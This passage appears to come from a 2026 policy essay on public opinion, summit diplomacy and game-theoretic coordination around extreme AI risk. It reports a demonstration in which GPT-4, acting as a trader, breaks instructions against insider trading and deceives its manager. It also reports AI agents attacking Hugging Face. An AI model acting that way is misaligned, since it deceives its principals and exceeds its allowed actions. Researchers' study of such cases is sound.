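AI looks far more important when pollsters ask a different question. In June 2026 Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration (GZERO Media (2026)). The longer period probably raised AI's ranking, because people expect AI to matter more later. Public Citizen (2026), a campaign group, cites a poll in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who would regulate AI because its risks are so large. But the wording of that question includes a reason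 to agree, and the pollsters didn't ask whether voters would desert their own party for such a candidate.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a better test. In exit polls that let voters name as many major factors in their decision as they liked, over half named AI data centres, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). That is a large share for an issue that hardly existed in the previous election, but about nine in ten named the cost of living, and about as many named government corruption. When voters had to choose a single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News (2026)).

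Large majorities opposed building a data centre in their community, and most of those opponents voted for Democrats. Two winning Democrats, Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, had made data centres central to their campaigns. It is hard to know how much this helped them, because voters were also unhappy about prices and only 38% approved of President Trump. Most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their community but still voted mainly for Republicans.

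Many people oppose data centres because of the noise, the water use or the electricity bills, so their opposition doesn't necessarily mean they fear losing control of AI. Voters who thought AI would do more harm than good were more likely to oppose a data centre, but the exit polls don't show that concern about extreme risk decided anyone's vote.

A small group can still matter in a close race. If 6% of voters care most about AI and one in six of them switches from one candidate to the other because of it, 1% of the electorate has moved and the margin changes by two points. But the candidates have to differ on AI for that to happen, and in October few Americans thought either party was better at handling it.

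### A party divide on pace

Until recently, AI divided American voters much less than most issues did. In June 2024, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over racing ahead, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. In early 2026, majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

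There are signs that this is changing. YouGov (2026) found around the end of May that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll in October, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said so. Between the two polls, Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", and Republicans may have followed him. The pollsters use different methods, which may account for part of the change. Their findings on age also conflict. YouGov found younger adults slightly more relaxed about the pace, while AP-NORC found people under 30 more worried than those over 60.

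Democrats and Republicans still agree on a lot. Most people in both parties want AI kept under human control, and Landymore reports that equal shares of Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The two sides disagree more about what to do. Among Harris voters, 58% supported a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters. Another 40% of Trump voters wanted development to continue. Even so, 63% of Republicans supported the Sanders and Casar bill in the Data for Progress poll, which suggests that many had not yet heard that their party opposed it.

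### Outside the West

The Politico poll covered only Western countries, and people elsewhere are often more hopeful about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Tangermann's *Désabusé et Méfiant* describes a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, which asked whether people were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. About half of Americans were, but only 16% of South Koreans were. South Korea is rich and uses a great deal of AI, so the difference isn't simply between rich and poor countries.

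Trust in government may be part of the explanation. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a KPMG study in which 86% of people in China and 70% in India were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49% in the United States and 45% in Britain. Someone who expects the government to deal with a danger has less reason to worry about it. But people in China may also be reluctant to criticise their government to a pollster.

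Many international surveys reach only people who are online. For example, Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries, including India and Brazil, for Google. In India, an online sample leaves out a large part of the rural population, and the people it includes are more likely to have jobs in which AI is useful.

People can also like AI products and still fear a catastrophe, just as they can enjoy flying and want strict rules for aircraft. Public First's 15-country poll included India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Vietnam, but its overall figure of just over a third could hide large differences between countries. Asking people in China and India about loss of control or extinction, in the same words used in the West, would help negotiators much more than asking again whether AI is exciting. Until such surveys exist, there isn't enough evidence to claim that the world's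 public agrees about extreme risk.

### Will it outlast September?

Most of these polls took place within a few weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation and the calls from company leaders to slow down. The opinions they recorded could fade as the news does. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public becomes alarmed about a problem, learns how costly a solution would be, and gradually loses interest.

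The best way to check whether the public agrees is to look at a poll question repeated in the same words. For several years, Pew has asked Americans whether they are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Year | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% |
| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |

The share of people concerned about AI jumped in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, then stayed at about half for two years. So a rise in concern during a burst of news can last. But the survey question covers every kind of concern, and we can't tell from it whether people became more afraid of catastrophe.

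In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). When Quinnipiac asked again at the end of September, after the alarming news, the figure was 53%. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but a change that small could be due to chance.

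Public support for slowing AI down is not new either. In April 2023, almost 70% of respondents supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development (Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* (2023)), and in July of that year, 72% of voters preferred slowing AI down to speeding it up. Data for Progress published its results the day after Coxon resigned, so most of its respondents had probably answered before they heard of him. The September warnings therefore cannot have created the public's caution, though they may have made people think about the issue more. The public's attention to the issue is more likely to fade than its opinion is to change.

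Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which opposes heavy regulation of new technology, told Politico that the poll showed a typical "tech panic". He pointed out that in every country except Spain at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI, and he expects fear to fall as they gain experience. Findings from the Foundation for American Innovation give him some support, since the most frequent users were the most optimistic and fewer voters felt worried than three years earlier. But optimists are more likely to start using AI, and Quinnipiac's figure rose by 11 points in a year when AI was becoming more common. People also learn little from using chatbots about whether a much more capable system would stay under control.

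The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the same core questions to about 1,300 Americans in February and March and again in June and July. A third round after September and the election could show whether the warnings changed people's answers, without the confusion of comparing different pollsters' results.

### What citizens say after briefing

Poll respondents may spend ten seconds on a question that experts have argued about for years. In a deliberative forum, organisers choose citizens at random, give them balanced material, let them question experts, and ask for their views after they have discussed the subject. The result shows what people might think if they had time to consider the subject.

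In 2019, two citizens' juries of 18 people each, one in Coventry and one in Manchester, spent five days discussing whether AI systems should have to explain their decisions, even if this made them less accurate. The jurors mostly preferred accuracy in medicine, but wanted explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. In a poll with the question "Should AI explain its decisions?", a large majority would probably have said yes, and the result would not have shown this distinction.

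Larger forums have not shown that information makes people more fearful. In 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one for Meta with more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants became more positive overall about AI's effects. Meta sells AI products and the forum was about chatbots, so this is weak evidence about extreme risk. A panel of 11 people who followed events around the Bletchley summit that year asked for a global body to govern AI, but a panel that small can't represent a country.

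None of these forums concentrated on loss of control or extinction, so it is unclear what citizens would conclude about those risks. The briefing would be the hardest part of a forum on them to get right. People became much more worried at the Harvard event on AI catastrophe, which centred on a book arguing for worry. A fair forum would need to hear from sceptics as well, and explain how widely researchers' estimates vary. It should also ask about the drawbacks of a slowdown, such as slower medical research or a lead for China, because voters will hear about those as soon as a government proposes one.

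Forums may also narrow the party divide. In 2019, a project called America in One Room brought together more than 500 American voters for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care and other disputed subjects. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. But a leader who acts on a forum's conclusions still has to persuade millions of people who did not read its briefing or join its discussions across party lines.

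## Persuading political leaders

Heads of government can act on AI before most voters care about it. Scientists and company executives brief them, researchers show them what the systems can do, accidents force them to respond, and other governments lobby them. Any of these can change what a leader says, but it is much harder to find cases in which they changed what the leader's country is obliged to do. A speech is therefore weak evidence that a government will act.

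### Briefings and the Bletchley summit

In May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. A week later all three signed the 22-word statement on extinction, and in June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament and proposed a body like the IPCC for AI. The signatories hadn't asked for any particular policy, so she could add her own.

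At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental. They also mentioned problems in keeping such models under control. The United States and China both signed, and the declaration is probably still the clearest statement about extreme risk that the two governments have made together.

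The signatories promised to cooperate on research and meet again, but they didn't promise to restrict anything. Sunak also had his own reasons to listen to the executives, since he wanted Britain to become a centre for AI safety and a summit was an easy way to start. The briefings may have persuaded him or given him a good opportunity, and the public record doesn't show which mattered more.

Members of the United States Congress received far more briefing but did less in response. From September to December 2023, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine private forums where executives, researchers and campaigners spoke to senators. At the first, he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and he said afterwards that everyone had raised a hand. They could all agree because they did not have to say what that role should be. One of the last forums dealt with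 "doomsday scenarios". In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a plan that called for $32 billion a year in AI research funding, but Congress passed no law on the most dangerous systems.

### Demonstrations

At Bletchley, the British group Apollo Research presented a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-4 acted as a trader at a struggling company. The model received an inside tip about a merger, bought shares despite instructions against insider trading, and then hid the reason from its manager. Such a demonstration shows a minister more vividly than a report would that a model can deceive the people it works for, but it doesn't show how often that happens or how much pressure the researchers had to apply first.

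Before President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, he had seen fake images of himself and heard a cloned voice. His aide Bruce Reed told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given Biden more to worry about. Officials had been working on the order for months, so the film can't have been the main cause.

An older case suggests how a demonstration can lead to policy. In June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, and asked his top general whether this could really happen. According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), the general told him a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought. Reagan signed a directive on computer security the following year. The film only prompted the question, and Reagan needed officials who could find the answer.

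Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025, and did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). The next election can therefore undo everything campaigners gain by persuading a president, unless those gains become law.

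### Paris and Delhi

Leaders had better evidence about AI's dangers at the Paris summit of February 2025 than at Bletchley, because the first full International AI Safety Report had come out less than two weeks earlier. Yet they talked about them much less. Vice President Vance gave a speech about opportunity, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France, and von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion across Europe. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign.

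Politics and competition had changed. Americans had elected a president who opposed Biden's approach, and in January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to the best American ones. Vance also warned the Europeans that excessive regulation could kill the industry. That same week the European Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. European leaders had worried about falling behind for some time before Vance arrived, and British officials denied following the Americans, so the American message may not have prompted either decision.

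In February 2026 more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at the next summit, in Delhi. They called for secure and trustworthy AI, and any commitments were voluntary. Three times as many countries signed as at Bletchley, probably in part because they were agreeing to so little. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

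### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had been attacked. OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, and published a technical report in August.

The attack's effect on company leaders is fairly easy to trace. The Associated Press quotes Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, which gave two reasons for slowing down: the attack and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He worried that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

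Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue drew a different lesson. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports that he told the UN Security Council, "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI." His company had used a Chinese model for its defence because comparable American tools were more restricted, and he concluded that the world needs more open-source AI. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so he had an interest in that conclusion, but his experience was real. A minister who heard both men could cite the attack as a reason either to restrict powerful models or to make them more widely available.

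Kratsios rejected global governance in February, before the attack, and again in September, after it, so the attack made no visible difference on that point. However, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials proposed something new before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. The attack probably made this easier to propose, though the timing alone can't prove it.

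### The Security Council hears the executives

France convened a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. The Council had also discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, and at the 2023 meeting China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. But this time the people building the technology asked for restraint. Amodei called AI a possible "risk to humanity as a whole", and Sam Altman said that people could "lose control of the future".

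Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons and to work out how to verify what models can do, according to Borenstein and Peltz (2026) in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*. He also wanted common standards for testing models for loss of control and misuse.

Yoshua Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", a stronger statement than any in the report of the UN panel he co-chairs. In Yeni Safak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, he also says that governments should not accept the companies' claim to be trapped in a race, because the companies' own choices create the race.

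Britain and the United States responded in opposite ways. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said of the executives, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Kratsios answered that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or create new global governance. Both had heard the same evidence, but most of the leading companies are American, so the United States has more to lose from common rules than Britain, which has more to gain from helping to set them. The United States can also veto any resolution of the Council, so the other members cannot bind it there even if they all agree.

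### Trump and the word "guardrails"

American newspapers reported several changes of mind by Trump in the autumn of 2026. Put in order, his remarks suggest a smaller change.

On 13 September, Trump warned against slowing AI down but was not against some guardrails (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also called warnings about AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" (MeriTalk, *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a 'Hoax'*). On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

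A week later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred name for AI) with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee on each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". Its value will depend on how independent the auditors are, as with the outside evaluators Anthropic has promised to accept. Still, his decision to sign suggests he thinks there is something to control.

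Trump's party lost the House and the Senate in the 3 November elections. In an interview broadcast five days later, he said, "I don't mind guardrails," and was open to working on them with Democrats, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He added that rules must not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he vowed to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. In the same remarks, he called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and said, "We have to be careful."

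Throughout these weeks Trump opposed international rules and anything that might let China take the lead. He never completely ruled out domestic safeguards, but never said which ones he would accept. His November remark may therefore reflect the new Congress more than a change in his beliefs about AI. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which could lead to stricter oversight, according to Vesti.bg's *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки*. Trump can veto their bills, but he may have to bargain with them over other things he wants.

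His argument in September was more defensible than the posts about a hoax. He said the government already has great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The administration has used some of that power to temporarily ban one of Anthropic's more advanced models. If existing law is enough to stop a reckless company, new rules might only add costs. But prosecutors usually act after the harm, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. Officials can step in earlier only if they know what a company is about to do, and Biden's order had required the largest developers to tell them.

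People with very different plans can also call for "guardrails", so a politician who promises them hasn't yet chosen among those plans. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, has said there should be "rules and guardrails" but calls slowing AI an "impossible endeavor". Senator Jacky Rosen, a Democrat, wants safeguards and asked Cruz to hold a hearing with the heads of the companies. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence, and wrote in a post quoted by VOA that this "can't wait until 2027".

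Investors, like voters and executives, put pressure on the president. The Nasdaq, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell by 5.5% on 5 November, and Vesti.bg reports that the election had made investors more worried about regulation slowing the industry. Share prices had also slipped on 14 September, after the executives called for a slower pace. A leader who judges his success partly by the stock market may give more weight to these falls than to warnings about losing control of AI.

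### What Beijing supports

Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should work together against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). China signed the Bletchley declaration three years earlier, so this position is more stable than the American one. But Xi did not say what should happen if developers cannot show that a system is controllable. A government can sincerely want human control and still want its companies to advance as fast as possible.

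China has shown no interest in slowing down. Its leadership and state-backed media described Amodei's warnings as fearmongering meant to give the United States an advantage, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump claimed that only China would be happy about limits on American AI. These suspicions are compatible because they fit different proposals. China could catch up if the United States slowed down alone, but a joint slowdown might keep the leading country in front.

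Trump justified his caution about regulating AI by saying that "China has no guardrails", as Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports. This is wrong as a general statement, because Chinese regulators have since 2023 required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. But those rules mainly cover what chatbots may say and do little about loss of control. It would be accurate to say that neither country has strong rules against the extreme risks.

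Chinese officials also have a reason to distrust American talk of safety, because an American request for restraint can look like another way of keeping China behind. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) reports that Xi and other Asian leaders want AI to be fairly shared as well as regulated.

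### The dialogue, the channel and the spoken understanding

After the Washington summit, on 25 September, the White House announced two agreements with China. The countries would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's version, published the next day, still used "AI".

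Neither government has publicly defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it's unclear what each side would have to tell the other. For example, when an American company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which has no obvious connection to the Chinese state, Washington might have decided that the attack didn't concern Beijing. But if the agents had kept spreading, they could have reached Chinese networks, and a warning would have been most useful before anyone knew whether they would.

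Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described his hopes for the US-China AI dialogue in a speech on 10 November. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that both sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but it is less clear how far it did. China's commerce ministry announced that a new Board of Trade, which came out of the same series of summits, held its first meeting on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen talks includes Xi's call for more communication on AI, but no mention of a session of the dialogue or a working channel.

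American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second round before Biden left office, which is a reason for caution about the new dialogue. Kratsios also says the new dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to Rediff (2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and in Xinhua's account Xi spoke of human control only in general terms.

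Even if both leaders meant it, the wording allows very different practices. A human is "involved" whether an officer approves each strike or switches on a system in the morning and lets it choose targets all day. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also said that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents, which gives it a motive to interpret the understanding loosely. The American army could easily have the same motive.

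Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in Lima in November 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more weapons, but it was only spoken, so either side could later deny having agreed to it. It may still be useful if officials turn it into a text, as they have done with other agreements that leaders first made in conversation.

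### Beliefs and obligations

The European Union has gone furthest in turning concern into law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice that explains these duties lists loss of control among the risks. Many of the legislators who voted for the act were probably not thinking about extinction. The Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT, mainly to protect people's safety and rights, and legislators added the rules on general-purpose models later.

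| Who | What leaders have said | What they have committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley signatories | AI could cause catastrophic harm | Research cooperation and further summits |
| European Union | Von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in 2023 | A binding law on the most capable models |
| Britain | The executives who warn of disaster "are right" | A promise to seek global standards in 2027 |
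| United States | The risks are manageable, and fears of a takeover are a "hoax" | A voluntary accord with companies, and talks with China |
| China | AI must always remain under human control | Talks with the United States, and domestic rules mainly on content |
| United States and China | Humans must be involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | Nothing in writing |

The G20 will test some of these positions. The Straits Times expects Trump and Xi to meet again at its summit in Miami in December 2026, and Britain takes over the chair afterwards. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reports, which is already an obstacle to Miliband's plan for common standards.

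## Turning shared belief into joint action

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take this to mean that each company would prefer to slow down only if its rivals did too. If so, both men already held the belief that campaigners want to spread, but it wasn't enough to make either stop.

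### A game with two developers

A simple game shows what such a belief can change. Two AI developers, A and B, each choose once whether to race or hold back, without seeing the other's choice. The table shows what they earn before any catastrophe, with A's earnings first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If anyone races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe in which each developer loses 20. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

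If A expects B to hold back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 − 20*p* on average by racing, so holding back is better if *p* is above 10%. If A expects B to race, the catastrophe threatens both whatever A does. A then gets −20*p* on average by holding back and 1 − 20*p* by racing, so racing is better by 1 however large the danger is.

Below 10%, the developers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always the best choice for each, although both would be better off if both held back. Above 10%, they face an assurance game, in which both holding back and both racing are stable outcomes because neither developer gains by switching alone. Greater fear of catastrophe can therefore give a developer a reason to match a rival's restraint, but no reason to hold back first if it expects the rival to race.

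A's choice then depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. If A puts that chance at *q*, holding back gives it 3*q* − 20*p*(1 − *q*) on average, and racing gives it 1 + 4*q* − 20*p*. Holding back is at least as good as racing when *q* is 1/(20*p* − 1) or more.

| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | Average result of racing alone | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | No amount is enough |
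| 10% | 3 | 100% |
| 15% | 2 | 50% |
| 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 50% | −5 | 11% |

Persuading a developer that the risk is 25% rather than 15% halves the trust it needs to refrain from racing. But persuading only one developer achieves nothing. If developer A believes the risk is 25% and developer B believes it is 5%, B will race, and A will too if it knows what B believes.

The developers can fail to hold back even if both put the risk at 25%. Suppose each thinks there is an 80% chance that the other is a sceptic who will race. Each then puts the chance that the other will hold back at 20% or less, below the 25% it needs to hold back itself, so they both race. Both would have held back if each had known what the other believed.

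### When restraint makes no difference

The game assumes that the danger disappears if both developers hold back. Suppose a third developer races whatever the first two do. The first two then face the same risk of catastrophe whether or not they race, so the expected loss no longer affects their choice. A compares 5 with 3 again and races, even if *p* is 90%. This is why an agreement has to include everyone who could cause the catastrophe, and why a company can sincerely fear AI and still argue that its own pause would be useless.

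The game can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two. If two racers double the danger, because either could make the fatal mistake, a developer reduces its own risk by stopping even when its rival continues. With the same earnings, stopping is then the best choice whatever the rival does, as long as a lone racer's chance of causing a catastrophe is above 10%. So it is worth asking how much of the danger one company could remove by itself before calling for a joint pause.

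*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. The danger depends on how far the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, so the leader can reduce it by pausing while its rival catches up. In one example, racing is the only stable outcome if the rate of disaster is below 0.5 on the model's scale. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and a safe pace are stable. Above 1, racing is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

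In this model, faster safety research also makes a safe pace easier to sustain, because a company that keeps to that pace gives up less growth. This could appeal to the 72% of surveyed AI researchers who want more safety research, including those who don't want a slowdown. But unlike the companies in the model, real companies may disagree about the size of the danger.

### Private fear and common knowledge

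The two developers race because each thinks the other is a sceptic, so they lack common knowledge of their shared fear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, David Hume argued in 1740 that people can coordinate only if they all know what behaviour to expect from one another.

People who share a fear may hide it from each other. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran (1991) argues that the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised even the people who took part because many people had hidden their dislike of their governments. This "preference falsification", as he calls it, made the governments look invincible and gave everyone else a reason to keep quiet. In *Persuasion*, he adds that weeks before the Russian revolution of February 1917, Lenin told an audience that he would never see the great revolution.

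Suppose ten senior researchers at an AI company all privately want to slow down. The first will say so whatever happens, the second will speak once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the second researcher instead needs to hear two colleagues first, only the first speaks, and the managers conclude that the other nine are content.

Silence is therefore weak evidence that people are unconcerned. But people can also hide doubts. At a company where colleagues often talk about extinction, someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated may sign a warning to fit in. An anonymous survey is better than a signed statement for finding out what people privately think, though a signed statement is better for showing them that others agree with them.

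The political scientist Michael Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that the purpose of public ceremonies is to let people know what others know. *From weddings to football, the value of communal activities* gives the example of a president's inauguration. Everyone watching knows that others are watching too, so nobody has to wonder whether other people know who the president is.

An experiment by Eric Arias supports the idea. According to CASBS, a research centre at Stanford University, he used a radio soap opera to try to change people's attitudes to violence against women. The programme did not significantly change the attitudes of people who listened alone at home, but it did have an effect when people heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings, where they knew that others were hearing it. Perhaps some of them also talked about it afterwards, so common knowledge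 may not explain the whole difference.

For AI, this suggests that ten private briefings may achieve less than one shared meeting. A minister who hears the evidence in a private briefing doesn't know whether her counterpart in a rival country has heard it or believed it. The dialogue between the United States and China could help each government learn this about the other, even before it produces any agreement. Petition organisers can also protect the first signatories by promising to publish nothing until, say, 200 colleagues have signed.

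However, a public statement mainly shows what people believe, and their rivals also need to know what they will do. A promise to hold back proves little, as the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 about games like this one. At a 15% chance of catastrophe, a developer that secretly plans to race gets an average payoff of 2 if its rival holds back and −2 if its rival races, so it has as much reason as an honest developer to say, "We will hold back if you do."

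### Fear of a line nobody can locate

Experiments suggest that people keep such promises under some conditions. In Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), 400 German students played a game for real money in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip anyone bought earned each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. The players announced non-binding pledges before buying.

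When the players knew that the threshold was 150, eight out of ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it. In both versions, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged.

In another version, the players knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200. All ten groups suffered the loss. They had proposed higher targets than the groups that knew the threshold, but they bought half as many chips, about 77 on average. Most players (82%) bought less than they had pledged.

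The value of one more chip explains this. If a group knows it needs 150 chips and the other nine players will buy 135, the tenth player's 15 chips decide whether everyone loses €15. They cost her €6, so they are worth buying. But if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, an extra chip within that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to her, plus the €0.05 that every chip earns her, but an expensive chip costs €1. The chip is worth €2 to the whole group, but she pays the full price herself.

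By the same reasoning, cooperation should return once the range is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this with 500 students in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. With a range of 145 to 155, four out of ten groups made certain they would avoid the loss, and each of the others had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With a range of 140 to 160, every group failed.

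In real life, better evidence may arrive after people have already begun to act. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six people play ten rounds and gave some of them an unexpected warning halfway through. The warning narrowed the range of possible thresholds, which had been $0 to $240.

| What players knew | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
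|---|---|
| The exact threshold, $120 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42% |
| $84 to $156 after the warning | 38% |
| $108 to $132 after the warning | 61% |

People given the narrow warning contributed more in the second half of the game, but the rise from 42% to 61% could be due to chance because each condition had only ten groups.

AI resembles the version of the game in which players don't know the threshold and fail to cooperate. Nobody knows which abilities would make an AI system impossible to control, and some experts doubt that such a threshold exists. Researchers also disagree about how likely the possible thresholds are. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that cooperation suffered most when players didn't know how likely the different thresholds were, although early signals of willingness to contribute helped.

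Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sees the same weakness in AI safety, writing that cooperation collapses when either the location of a threshold or its consequences are uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg, whose work he draws on, found that only uncertainty about the location had this effect. Negotiators therefore probably don't have to settle whether a catastrophe would kill a million people or everyone, as long as they agree that it would be terrible. Agreeing on roughly where the danger begins would help much more.

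The comparison with AI is limited because the participants were students risking €15 rather than governments, and because a few AI companies can monitor and respond to one another over several years. Hurlstone and colleagues also report that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold, so an uncertain danger still helps somewhat. But the results are evidence that fear alone will not hold an agreement together.

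Negotiators could set their own limit, such as a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. If the limit were exact, everyone would know who had exceeded it. But exceeding it wouldn't automatically cause a disaster, so the other parties would have to punish violators themselves.

### The Manhattan Trap

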